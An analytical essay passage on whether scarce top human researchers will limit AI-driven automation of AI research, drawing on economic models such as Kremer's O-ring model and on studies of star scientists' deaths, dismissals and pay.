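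Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if computing power is scarce, it makes sense for a company to run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as the best human's, because the company could not test the extra ideas. This holds only if the best people already have more good ideas than the company can test, and if AI can't also weed out bad ideas with little computing power before testing.

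### Which parts of AI research resemble which model

The Olmo project contains both kinds of work. Choosing mathematics data was a search, in which a bad source wasted only a short test run. In terms of the table, the team's tests for small models had raised ρ. Much of model tuning works the same way, and so does speeding up code, where a timer shows whether an attempt succeeded. AI that produces more attempts is useful here even if most of them are poor.

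The final training run is much closer to the shuttle, because a bug in the data pipeline or an unstable setting can waste weeks on an expensive cluster. Kremer's model has a version for work done in stages, with a check after each. The best workers belong at the late stages, because a mistake there destroys all the earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he added the face and hands if their work was good enough. A company that follows this logic would let AI prepare and test a training recipe, and have its most reliable people approve the full-size run.

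One weak step can also spoil an evaluation, and the error is harder to notice than a crashed run because leaked test questions or a faulty grading script still produce a plausible score. If a team uses that score to choose among thousands of ideas, the search will favour ideas that exploit the error. Cheap AI labour makes this worse because the team can try more ideas, which makes it more likely to find one that scores well for the wrong reason.

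Backups can strengthen some weak links, and in those cases quantity does replace quality. Kremer mentions a second pilot who takes over if the first fails. If each pilot independently succeeds 90% of the time, at least one of them succeeds 99% of the time. With the same odds at each step, a ten-step project's chance of success would rise from 35% to 90% if every step had a backup and people could always tell which attempt was right. AI makes backups easy to add, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and a backup doesn't help when it fails in the same way as the first attempt.

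Better AI might not make weak links rarer, either. Kremer shows that companies with higher-skilled workers take on products with more steps. If each step has a 99% chance of success, a hundred steps will all succeed only 37% of the time, about as often as ten steps with a 90% chance each. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss this possibility in their podcast episode *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, and find O-ring logic most convincing for an individual's work and much less so for a whole economy, which can reorganise around a weak link. For example, space travel once depended on the shuttle, but there are now several ways into orbit. AI research as a whole has the same protection, because several companies pursue different approaches and one failed project does not stop the others.

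The choice of research direction fits neither model well. It resembles a search in that a field can pursue many directions and keep the one that works. But a single company can afford only a few large projects, and a poor choice may take a year or more to show, so nobody can check it after the first stage the way Rembrandt could check the canvas. The result therefore depends a good deal on the judgement of whoever chooses.

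## What changes if only a few people can do the remaining tasks?

The ceilings calculated earlier assume that a researcher whose task is taken over by AI can move to any remaining task and do it as well as anyone else. But if the remaining task is deciding which of a hundred ideas deserves a two-month training run, most of the staff may be unable to help.

Splitting research into tasks also answers only part of Tadepalli's objection that no number of first-year students would match Alec Radford. Under this approach, quality and quantity are still interchangeable within a single task, so enough poor judges equal one good one. Tadepalli admits this and finds the assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. It seems right for labelling data, where twenty slow workers can replace ten fast ones, but it is much less convincing for choosing a research direction, which is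 probably what people mean when they mention Radford.

### When staff cannot switch

To see how much this matters, suppose that only experts can do a share h of research tasks, and that experts make up the same share h of the staff. Everyone else works on the other tasks. Every task gets the same amount of labour, and total output is 1. AI then makes all the other tasks free. The ordinary researchers have nothing useful left to do, and the hard tasks get exactly as much labour as before. The task formula gives an output of

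h^(−σ/(1−σ))

With h at 10%, output rises by these factors:

| σ | Staff cannot switch | Everyone can switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | about 37 | about 370 |

The values in the left column are always ten times lower, because letting everyone switch to the hard tasks would put ten times as many people on each one. At σ = 0, free help with 90% of the work has no effect, because the experts were already working at full capacity.

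These figures are an illustration, not an estimate. They assume unlimited AI labour, a fixed set of hard tasks, and a staff divided into people who can do those tasks and people who can't do them at all. Real laboratories fall somewhere between the two columns, because a competent engineer can usually do some of a top researcher's work, though less well.

The calculation also assumes that the company has the right number of experts. If experts make up only 1% of the staff but 10% of the tasks need them, the shortage of experts was already limiting research before AI arrived. At σ = 0.5, unlimited AI labor on all the other tasks would then raise output by a factor of only 1.8. But many top researchers spend part of the week on work that AI can take over. If half of their time goes to debugging and meetings that AI makes unnecessary, they have twice as much time for the hard tasks, and the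 company's output is twice what it would otherwise have been.

Once the other tasks no longer limit output, output is proportional to the labour that goes into the hard tasks. A company with 100 researchers that goes from 10 experts to 20 therefore doubles its output whatever σ is, and one that could train all 100 would reach the output in the right-hand column. But experts have to do much of the teaching. If each expert spends a fifth of the week training one junior colleague, and training takes five years, output falls by 20% for those five years and then rises to twice its original level. That is worthwhile if the hard tasks stay with people for decades, but not if AI will master them in two years. Hiring experts from a competitor is quicker, but it doesn't increase the number of experts in the field.

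### Abundant labour and a scarce input

Economists have studied the same situation in the wider economy, where digital technology has made many kinds of ordinary labour and capital cheap. *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks* (Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques, 2021) proposes that growth is still limited by a third input, besides ordinary labour and capital, that digital technology cannot duplicate. An earlier version of the paper called this input "genius". The later version calls it a "bottleneck" input, which need not be a person's talent.

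In their model, making ordinary labour more productive can lower its pay if it is a strong enough complement to the scarce input. For example, if σ = 0.5 and output equals 1/(1/labour + 1/expertise), one unit of ordinary labour and one of expertise produce an output of 0.5. If each input earns what an extra unit of it would add, each receives 0.25. If AI then makes ordinary labour nine times as productive, output rises to 0.9, but ordinary labour earns only 0.09 in total, while the expert earns 0.81. Output can never exceed 1, however productive ordinary labour becomes.

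So as long as AI only assists, each increase in its labour speeds up research by less, and the experts receive most of the gains. An AI equal to the experts would break the model's central assumption by adding to the supply of expertise, the scarce input. With nine units of each input, output would be 4.5, and each unit of expertise would earn 0.25 again. Research would go five times as fast as when only ordinary labour is abundant, and a human expert would lose more than two thirds of their pay.

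The model can explain why cheap computing has not produced faster growth, but other explanations fit the same facts, and the aggregate data do not show what the scarce input is. In a technology company, it could be exceptional researchers, trusted managers or good data.

### Tools that leave judgement to people

If the scarce input in a laboratory is human judgement, it helps to know which kind. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, separate the skill of carrying out an improvement from the skill of noticing that one is possible, which they call "opportunity judgment". (The title comes from Steve Jobs, who described the computer as a bicycle for the mind.) A worker improves a product one step at a time. At each step the worker spots another possible improvement with probability γ, and the process ends when they fail to spot one. If each improvement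 is worth M after costs, the expected value of the whole process is

γM / (1 − γ)

A researcher who spots the next improvement 90% of the time produces 9M on average, and one who spots it half the time produces M. If both use an AI tool that doubles the value of each improvement, they produce 18M and 2M, so the gap between them grows from 8M to 16M.

The cognitive tool also makes up for weak implementation skills, which narrows the differences in how well people perform. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect inequality to fall at first, while the tool replaces skilled implementation, and perhaps to rise later, when most of the remaining inequality comes from differences in judgement. Another kind of judgement, knowing what to do once the facts are clear, usually becomes more valuable too, unless people respond to the tool by putting in much less effort.

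In this model, a better tool makes each improvement easier or more valuable, but work still stops when the researcher runs out of ideas, unless AI can spot opportunities too. An AI with a γ of 0.9 would bring the weaker researcher up to 18M and remove the stronger one's advantage.

### Experts who handle the exceptions

Top researchers usually help other people who get stuck in their work, rather than doing a fixed set of tasks alone. The economist Luis Garicano introduced a model of this arrangement in 2000, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) added AI to it.

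Each worker takes on a problem of unknown difficulty. A worker with knowledge z can solve a share z of all problems and passes the others to a "solver" who knows more. Each request takes up a fraction c of the time a worker spends on a problem, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support

n = 1 / (c · (1 − z))

workers. If c is 0.1 and the workers solve half of their problems, a solver can support 20 of them. If they solve 90%, a solver can support 100. The solver's knowledge goes further because the workers ask for help less often.

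In the next table, AI agents do the routine work, and there are more of them than people could supervise. The expert can solve 95% of all problems, and c is again 0.1. The last column compares the team's output with what the same AI agents would solve without help.

| AI solves alone | AI agents per expert | Problems the team solves | Problems the expert adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 19 | 9 |
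| 80% | 50 | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 94% | about 167 | about 158 | about 1.7 |

The team solves far more problems as AI improves, while the expert's own contribution shrinks. The last column is also what the expert earns, because a company could leave the AI agents to work alone instead of paying more.

Someone who could solve every problem would instead add 10 problems in every row, because the growing number of agents would exactly offset their falling failure rate. Once AI could also solve every problem, that person would be worth no more than one additional AI agent, which solves one problem in the same time. The value of the best people can therefore stay high until AI matches them and then fall sharply. Ide and Talamàs find that, compared with having no AI, some people at the top always gain from autonomous AI that can't solve every problem, but the most knowledgeable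 people lose once it can. Anyone who can solve exactly the same problems as the AI also loses, so the people at the top who gain must be able to solve problems it can't.

The effect on everyone else depends on how capable AI is. If AI matches ordinary workers, it pushes some of them into solving problems. The best solvers move to supervising AI, and the remaining human workers have to rely on less knowledgeable people for help. Ide and Talamàs point to investment banks, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI does work that used to involve them. If AI matches solvers, it instead gives beginners cheap advice and pushes the weaker solvers back into routine work. If AI can advise but not work alone, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, but total output is lower.

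The distance between junior and senior researchers could matter a good deal in AI research, because working with a senior researcher is one way to learn judgement. Ide and Talamàs hold each person's knowledge fixed, so their model leaves out this loss of learning. A company could get more from its current experts while training fewer new ones.

How far the results apply to the pace of research depends on whether unsolved problems hold up other work. In the model they don't, so AI agents without an expert still solve their usual share. In a research project, one unsolved problem can block everything after it. If every project needs an expert to get past its hard problems, the number of projects the experts can support limits the whole field. That number doubles each time AI halves the share of problems it cannot solve.

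The model also ranks all knowledge on a single scale, so whoever knows more can solve everything that others can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and lets AI know more than people in one area and less in another. Suppose a problem has two independent parts. AI can handle 90% of the first kind and 40% of the second, while a human expert can handle 40% of the first and 90% of the second. Each would solve 36% of the problems alone, but together they would solve 81% if each took the part they were better at. An AI that is better than Radford at mathematics but worse at judging experiments would not replace Radford, and the two might be worth more together than either is alone.

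### Genius on demand

Dario Amodei has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center". *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) presents another model, this one of what such a country would leave for human geniuses to do. It defines a genius as someone who works out an answer from scratch when existing knowledge is not enough. Its example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who supposedly solved a trick puzzle instantly by summing an infinite series, without noticing the shortcut.

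In the model, questions lie on a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from that answer, and their work is worth 1 − d/q at distance d from it and nothing beyond distance q. A genius can answer any question, but the cost rises with distance, so the answer is worth 1 − ηd². A manager assigns each question to a routine worker or a genius.

When geniuses are scarce, the manager should usually keep them away from the most distant questions, where even they do less well. They add the most on questions just beyond the reach of routine workers. When AI geniuses are abundant, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from anything known, because their advantage over AI is greatest at the far ends of the line. That advantage is (η_AI − η)d², where η_AI is the AI's cost parameter. AI takes the other questions, and in the long run it also takes all of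 the routine work if η_AI is at most 1/q².

To put numbers on this, let q be 0.25 and η be 1, and give human geniuses enough time for 10% of the questions.

| | Average value per question | Part that human geniuses add |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| AI geniuses with twice the human cost | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| AI geniuses equal to human ones | 0.92 | 0 |

In *Genius on Demand*, even AI that is clearly worse than a human genius brings most of the gain, because there is so much of it, and removes about three quarters of what the human geniuses added. In the hierarchy model, by contrast, the very best person keeps their full value until the end. The results differ because weaker AI in *Genius on Demand* can already answer every question, only at a higher cost, while in the hierarchy model it fails completely at some problems.

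For AI research, the model suggests that top people would spend less time rescuing stuck projects and more on unusual directions with little earlier work to build on. But it leaves out two features of research. The manager in the model already knows how far each question is from existing knowledge, while in a laboratory working that out is part of the judgement that is supposed to be scarce. And a genius's answer in the model doesn't help with later questions, whereas a discovery in AI research makes the next one easier for everybody. The figures therefore measure the value of a single round of answers, not a rate of progress.

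### Copying an expert

Human expertise is scarce partly because it is hard to pass on. A researcher who knows which results to trust often cannot write down how they know, and can work on only a limited number of projects at once. Ide and Talamàs point out that AI can learn this knowledge from examples and then use it on every available processor. Each of the ten experts in the staffing calculation took years to train. If an AI learns to do their tasks equally well, and the company has enough computing power to run 990 copies, the company has the equivalent of 1,000 experts. If these tasks are still the only limit on research output, output rises a hundredfold.

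Computing power then determines how many experts there are and affects what the human experts earn. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computers can do all the work essential for growth, and finds that wages approach the cost of the computing needed to replace people. A brilliant researcher's pay would then depend on the price of chips, even if such researchers remained rare.

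The gain is much harder to predict when AI is slightly worse than the experts. If quantity can replace quality within a single task, as Tadepalli assumes, a thousand slightly worse copies are nearly as good as a thousand experts, but if it can't, the copies might never produce what one expert could. Which is true probably depends on whether anyone can recognise the best attempt, as in the earlier example of choosing among ideas.

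Even AI that matches the top researchers won't end their scarcity unless companies let it work without a person. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), a reply to *Genius on Demand*, Garicano argued that when computing power is plentiful, income depends more on AI's autonomy than on its knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and within a year or so AI systems were beating radiologists on some tests. Yet in 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs, because unusual cases and legal liability kept a person involved in each diagnosis. If an AI company required a senior researcher to approve every large training run, those researchers' time would stay scarce even after AI could make the decision equally well.

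Garicano expects well-defined problems to become the scarce input if AI is autonomous and there is more computing power than work for it to do. Someone has to turn a vague need into a task that AI can attempt, supply the data and check the result. If this costs less than the AI's work is worth, companies keep creating new tasks until computing power is scarce again. In AI research, the vague need might be "make the model more honest", and part of top researchers' work is to turn it into a sequence of experiments with a trustworthy measure of success. If AI could run any experiment as well as these researchers but could not define one, they would be as scarce as before.

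## How much does science depend on its top people?

A small number of scientists produce far more than their peers, but that doesn't prove they are irreplaceable. They may not make their colleagues more productive, and even if they do, their field may be able to manage without them. Economists have looked for better evidence, mostly in biology, by studying what happened when eminent scientists died, lost their posts or moved to another university.

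### Unequal output

Alfred Lotka observed in 1926 that 6% of physicists wrote more than half of all papers, or about 16 times as many per person as the other 94%. *Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) cites a more recent example from GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences. The top 0.75% of contributors supplied almost 17% of the contributions, or about 27 times as many per person as everyone else.

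Such figures can exaggerate what science would lose without these people. In the life sciences, the head of a laboratory is listed as the last author on research that junior colleagues carried out, so anyone with a large laboratory looks prolific. Another able scientist might have done nearly as much with the same staff and grants. Races to publish first add to the inequality. If two groups are about to publish the same discovery, the one that finishes a week earlier gets most of the credit, even though without it the discovery would have come only a week later.

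### What collaborators lose

Star scientists choose good collaborators, so the fact that their collaborators publish a lot doesn't show that the stars helped. To address this, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger and while still active in research. "Eminent" means roughly the top 5% of the profession, judged by grants, citations, patents and prizes. The study compared the coauthors in 5,267 pairs of a star and a coauthor with similar scientists whose star collaborators were still alive.

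After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. This measure of output gives more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. The decline took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because coauthors were still working through the star's last ideas. When the team gave the comparison group made-up death dates, the effect disappeared, as expected.

The average star had 47 coauthors. If they all published the same amount and each lost 5 to 8% of their output, the total loss equaled the output of between two and four coauthors.

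The star's ideas seem to have mattered more to coauthors than the star's influence over grants and jobs. If influence had mattered most, coauthors should have lost more when the star had ties to the panels that award grants, and former students should have lost more than others. Azoulay and colleagues found neither. Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics did lose more, about 12%, and so did the coauthors of the most cited stars. Coauthors who had worked at the same institution as the star lost no more than those far away. However, the team could not test whether stars had also used their influence with journal editors to help coauthors.

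Star scientists differ in how much they help others. Oettl measured this using the acknowledgements in about 50,000 articles from a leading immunology journal, because scientists usually thank people who commented on a paper or supplied materials. Oettl classed immunologists as helpful once they reached the top 20% for acknowledgements in any year, and as productive once they reached the top 5% for both citations and number of papers weighted by journal. Oettl then looked at the coauthors of 149 immunologists who had died.

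| Immunologist who died | Number | Quality of coauthors' output, compared with the last row |
|---|---|---|
| Productive and helpful | 35 | 16% lower |
| Helpful only | 28 | 14% lower |
| Productive only | 17 | No clear difference |
| Neither | 69 | – |

The coauthors of helpful scientists kept publishing as many papers, but in less influential journals. Criticism and advice mattered more than technical help or materials. Only 17 scientists were productive but not helpful, so Oettl could easily have missed a moderate effect in that group. Still, the 28 helpful scientists with ordinary publication records mattered a good deal to their coauthors, and a ranking by output would not have put them near the top. An AI company that ranked its researchers by the number of improvements credited to them could similarly undervalue someone who keeps noticing flaws in other people's experiments.

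Ordinary colleagues can be hard to replace too. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) linked American patents to tax records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after the death, their co-inventors earned about 4% less than similar inventors who had not lost a partner, and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The effect was larger when the inventor who died was exceptional, but those cases did not explain the average result. The losses were greatest among people who had worked together closely, and most of the missing patents were ones the pair would have produced jointly.

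Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners get better at working together over several projects, and that when one dies, the survivor has to start over with someone new. Some of what coauthors lose when a star dies is therefore presumably the experience of working together, which has little to do with the star's talent.

### What the field loses

Even if a star's coauthors never recover, other people may take up the work. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studies subfields instead of coauthors. Its title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. The team identified 452 life scientists who had died while still active, and found their subfields with an algorithm that matches papers by topic. They then compared each subfield with similar ones whose stars had lived.

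Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Since collaborators had accounted for only about 11% of the work, the smaller percentage rise outweighed the fall:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

The team's direct estimate of the overall change was about +5.2%, but it was too imprecise to rule out no change. Neither figure includes the star's own papers, so the subfield also lost whatever the star would have written. The newcomers' contribution grew over time and made up for the collaborators' decline after five years.

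The growth came mostly from researchers who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer work from outside it, and rarely built on the star's papers. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers, so the newcomers were not producing only minor results.

Very few of the stars could have kept outsiders away directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the main panels that review grant applications, and three others edited journals. Newcomers arrived mainly where the dead scientist had been especially accomplished, and Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had not wanted to challenge a leading figure. A star's allies may also keep newcomers out after the star's death. Fewer came to subfields where the star's collaborators held influential positions or most of the funding, though the differences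 were often too small to be statistically reliable.

*Two sides of the same coin*, a statistical analysis of patents, found a similar trade-off. Patents with a star inventor on the team had more technological impact but were less novel. This is only a correlation, and a company may put its stars on projects that build on its existing products.

These results count against the idea that a field depends on any one person. The star was very hard for close collaborators to replace, but within about five years other people were doing important work in the subfield, in a different direction. The results don't show that science would be better off without its stars. The subfields that gained most were also those where the star's work had been losing momentum, and a scientist who holds a field back late in their career may have created it decades earlier. The newcomers also wrote no more papers in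 total than before, because they moved from other subfields.

AI research might adjust less smoothly. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where a few large teams control the equipment. A biologist can often test a new idea with an ordinary grant, but testing a new way to train the largest AI models requires a cluster that only a few companies own. A senior researcher who decides which projects get processors can therefore directly block a rival approach, which most of the biologists in their study could not do. Five years is also a very long time in AI, where a company that took even two years to replace a key person could fall far behind.

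### Losing many scientists at once

When one star scientist dies, others remain to take over. Seeing what happens when many leave together would help show whether top scientists matter as a group. In 1933 the new Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

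The economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals in *Peer Effects in Science* to study the people who stayed. Professors published as much as before, even if their department had lost excellent colleagues. But they did depend on their coauthors, who often worked elsewhere. PhD students did much worse when the quality of the local professors fell, presumably because they had no network yet.

In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared how university departments were affected by losing scientists and by losing buildings to bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10% of a department's scientific staff, weighted by quality, reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments later recovered.

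The damage lasted partly because departments that had lost their stars found it harder to attract other good scientists. This explains how a department could decline for decades while its remaining professors were as productive as ever. The damage to science was smaller than the damage to these departments, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, and the people who would have joined them in Germany could go elsewhere.

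Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *How stars matter*, studied 140 departments of evolutionary biology from 1980 to 2008 and found that output per scientist rose by 46% after a star arrived. The scientists already there did not become more productive on average, because those working on topics related to the star's produced more while the others produced less, perhaps because money and attention went to the star's area. Most of the gain came from later recruits, whose average quality rose by 64%.

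Part of the 46% has other causes. A department that receives a large donation, for example, may use it to hire a star and several other good people. Further tests supported a causal interpretation, but Agrawal, McHale and Oettl remain cautious about it. They also point out that when one department recruits better people, other departments lose them, so total research output may hardly change. IESE Business School's *Why hiring star talent may undercut other employees and the company* (2018) similarly warns that existing staff are unlikely to benefit in many settings once a company has moved resources to a star.

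These results suggest that an AI company that loses its best people may decline because others no longer want to join it, but if those people all go to a competitor, the field may progress at much the same pace. None of the studies shows what would happen if a whole field had half as many stars. They also don't show what would happen if the number of stars stayed fixed while everything else in research became a hundred times more abundant, which is the case that the argument for top researchers being a bottleneck depends on.

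These studies also define a star broadly. In the studies of deaths, one life scientist in twenty counted as a star, while the claim about AI concerns perhaps a few dozen people. Since the most cited stars had the largest effect on their coauthors, the very best researchers could have an effect well above the averages in these studies.

### Strong and weak members of a team

Ahmadpoor and Jones found that a team's impact is typically close to the harmonic average of its members' impact. They first had to measure each member's impact, which is difficult because it is visible mainly in joint papers, and a joint paper's impact depends on everyone who worked on it. Ahmadpoor and Jones therefore used the whole network of collaborations to calculate a citation index for each person that accounts for every coauthor. The index predicted the success of papers outside the original data better than existing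 measures did, and it better identified who became a member of the US National Academy of Sciences.

They then looked for the type of average that best predicts a team's impact from the indices of its members. For a team of n people with indices a₁ to aₙ, the general formula is

team impact ∝ [(a₁^θ + … + aₙ^θ) / n]^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As θ rises, the strongest member counts for more, until at very high values nobody else matters. Lowering θ does the same for the weakest member. A θ of −1 gives the harmonic average, which the table compares with the ordinary average for a team of two.

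| Individual indices | Ordinary average | Harmonic average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 and 10 | 55 | 18 |
| 1,000 and 10 | 505 | 20 |
| 100 and 20 | 60 | 33 |
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 100 |

Replacing the stronger member of the second team with someone ten times better raises the team's impact by only 9%, while making the weaker member twice as good raises it by 83%. However good one partner is, a team of two can never do more than twice as well as the other partner's ability would suggest.

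The economics blog post *Watch out for the weakies!* (Marginal Revolution, 2019) presented the result as an O-ring model of research. The result resembles that model in two respects. Weak members lower a team's impact, and people of similar impact tend to work together in every field of science and patenting, as Kremer's sorting result predicts. With two researchers at 100 and two at 10, pairing researchers of equal impact gives a total impact of 110, while mixed pairs give 36.

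But the harmonic average does not magnify gains in skill as Kremer's model does. If both members of a two-person team become twice as good, the harmonic average doubles. In Kremer's model, doubling everyone's skill would quadruple the output of a two-step process and raise that of a ten-step process about a thousandfold. One weak member also does less damage. In a ten-person team with nine members at 100 and one at 10, the harmonic average is still 53. Weak members seem to hold back ordinary research teams, but less than Kremer's model would predict.

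A star's apparent importance in the table also depends on the team. A star adds little to a weak team, but in a team of two stars, replacing one of them with a researcher at 10 reduces the impact by 82%. If frontier AI research happens mostly in teams of excellent people, each of them could be very hard to replace, even though the same person would accomplish much less with average colleagues.

These numbers don't measure the effect of swapping people at random. A professor may give a new student a safe, minor project and save the ambitious one for an experienced colleague. The student's paper then receives fewer citations because of its topic rather than the quality of the student's work.

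### The market for top AI researchers

In June 2026, two famous researchers announced within 48 hours of each other that they were leaving Google DeepMind. Noam Shazeer, who had helped build Google's first chatbot based on a large language model, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. The following Monday, shares in Google's parent company fell by more than 5%. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, Kahn (2026) attributes the drop to the news.

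The fall in the share price shows that investors took the departures seriously, but it doesn't measure how much research Google lost. Investors may have concluded that two well-informed people saw better prospects elsewhere, which would be bad news about Google even if neither person's work mattered much. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, takes this view of Jumper's move and doubts that money was the reason.

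The departures also cannot explain the difficulties that Google DeepMind already had. Its best models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, and it was releasing new ones more slowly than Anthropic. Current and former employees complained of bureaucracy and an aversion to risk. A scientist's sudden death is unrelated to how well the laboratory is doing, but a researcher may resign because the laboratory is in trouble, so a later decline would not show that the resignation caused it.

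The new employers may also gain less than Google loses. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl cite research on star financial analysts, whose performance fell when they changed firms. It fell less if they joined a more capable firm or brought colleagues with them. The same could well happen to AI researchers who depend on a company's internal tools and longtime colleagues.

Companies still pay very large sums for top researchers. According to Kahn, Google gave selected DeepMind researchers special stock awards that vest faster than usual, because rivals such as Meta's Superintelligence Lab were offering "gargantuan" pay packages. Shazeer had returned to Google in 2024 as part of a reported $2.7 billion deal with his start-up, Character.ai. Google also licensed the company's technology and rehired Shazeer's cofounder, so the full amount was not for one researcher, but Shazeer is thought to have made hundreds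 of millions of dollars from the deal.

Technology executives have long claimed that the best people are worth such sums. Oettl quotes Alan Eustace, then a vice president at Google, who said in 2005 that a top engineer was worth at least 300 times as much as an average one. In 2011 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said an exceptional person was 100 times better than a "pretty good" one. Both were employers giving their impressions of technology staff in general, long before the current AI boom. Their figures also aren't directly comparable, because a "pretty good" person may be well above average.

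A measured ratio for AI researchers would be hard to interpret as well. Someone who decides how to use 10,000 processors will have more impressive results than someone with 100, even if the two are equally able. To separate ability from resources, a company would have to give a top researcher and a median one similar budgets, preferably for similar problems, and compare their results over several projects, because luck plays a large part in whether a research idea works.

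### What high pay measures

A small difference in ability can justify very high pay. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing for research, and the best available research director gets 2% more out of it than the next candidate would. That 2% is worth $200 million a year, so it could make sense to pay the better candidate far more. But if the company had to hire the next candidate, its research would slow down only slightly. Pay depends on the size of the budget a person directs as well as on how good their decisions are.

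Rivalry can raise pay further. Suppose two evenly matched companies are competing for a winner-take-all market worth $10 billion, and a certain researcher would raise either company's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If the researcher would otherwise retire, the first company gains five percentage points by hiring them, worth $500 million. If the researcher would otherwise join the competitor, the first company's chance would fall to 45%, so hiring them is worth ten points, or $1 billion. The competitor makes the same calculation, so the two could bid the researcher's pay up to nearly $1 billion. Yet one of the companies would have won anyway, perhaps only a few weeks later without this researcher, so the pay would be a very poor guide to the researcher's effect on AI progress.

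Researchers also know things their previous employers have not published. Even someone who takes no documents and respects every confidentiality agreement will remember which approaches failed. If a laboratory spent $300 million on experiments to find a good training recipe, a competitor could save much of that by hiring a person who has seen the results, even if that person never has another good idea. This helps the competitor catch up but does much less to advance the best work in the field. A company may also pay its own staff more so that they don't take such knowledge to a competitor.

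If a star's reputation attracts better recruits, as in evolutionary biology, a company may also pay the star for attracting them. These recruits are valuable to the company, but most of them would have done AI research somewhere else.

Detailed pay records could help separate these explanations. If companies are mainly buying secrets, they should also pay well for average members of a leading team, and offers should fall a year or two after someone leaves that team. If they are buying judgement, the premium should last, and it should go to people who have made good decisions at more than one company. Rivalry would be harder to detect, because it raises pay for any scarce person who might help a competitor. The best sign would be a researcher whose offers rise sharply when a second company starts bidding, even though their work has not changed.

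## Which parts of AI research do the best people still do better?

Studies of deaths, dismissals and salaries compare scientists with one another, but how long top researchers can limit AI research depends on how they compare with AI. That comparison varies a lot by task.

### What researchers expected to stay human

All eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected AI to take over engineering first, but they disagreed about when. One thought a productivity gain of 20 to 50% within five years would be extremely optimistic. Two others expected that by then AI agents would run whole experiments from a plain-language description. Most doubted that AI would soon manage a task such as swapping one component of a language model for a more efficient version and testing the result, and one of them had spent at least a month on this kind of work.

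They thought AI was unreliable, planned poorly when the goal was open-ended, and lacked deep reasoning and novelty. Unreliable engineering also makes it harder to judge ideas. If an agent tests a new model design and reports that the design failed, the researcher can't tell whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake.

The interviewees seem to have predicted the order correctly but mostly underestimated the pace. By 2026 AI wrote most of the code at leading companies. Anthropic also cites a benchmark on reproducing research results, where AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later.

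Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Fifteen, including both sceptics and optimists, distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Some called the missing ability creativity, and others research taste.

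Two interviewees thought the main difficulty was evaluating ideas, since AI can already produce any number of them. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. This may be especially hard for models because they tend to learn what is typical in their data, not what is exceptional. In the earlier search example, this would mean a low ρ, so thousands of extra ideas would add little. A scientist at a frontier company argued that once a model can evaluate and rank its own answers, human time will stop being a constraint on progress.

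These counts do not come from a representative sample of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some because they had written about self-improving AI and others because an earlier interviewee had suggested them, and 25 accepted. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies.

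### How much AI companies leave to people

Measuring what AI does now requires a list of the work. The US government's occupational database covers the whole job of a computer research scientist in 15 tasks, one of which could apply to almost any hardware or software problem. Epoch AI proposed a much finer list in June 2026. It divides the category "Run", for example, into monitoring training runs, keeping computer clusters healthy and keeping finished models available to users, then divides each of these into single tasks. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It went into extra detail on decisions that require taste, such as whether to scale up a recipe for post-training, because people disagree about those.

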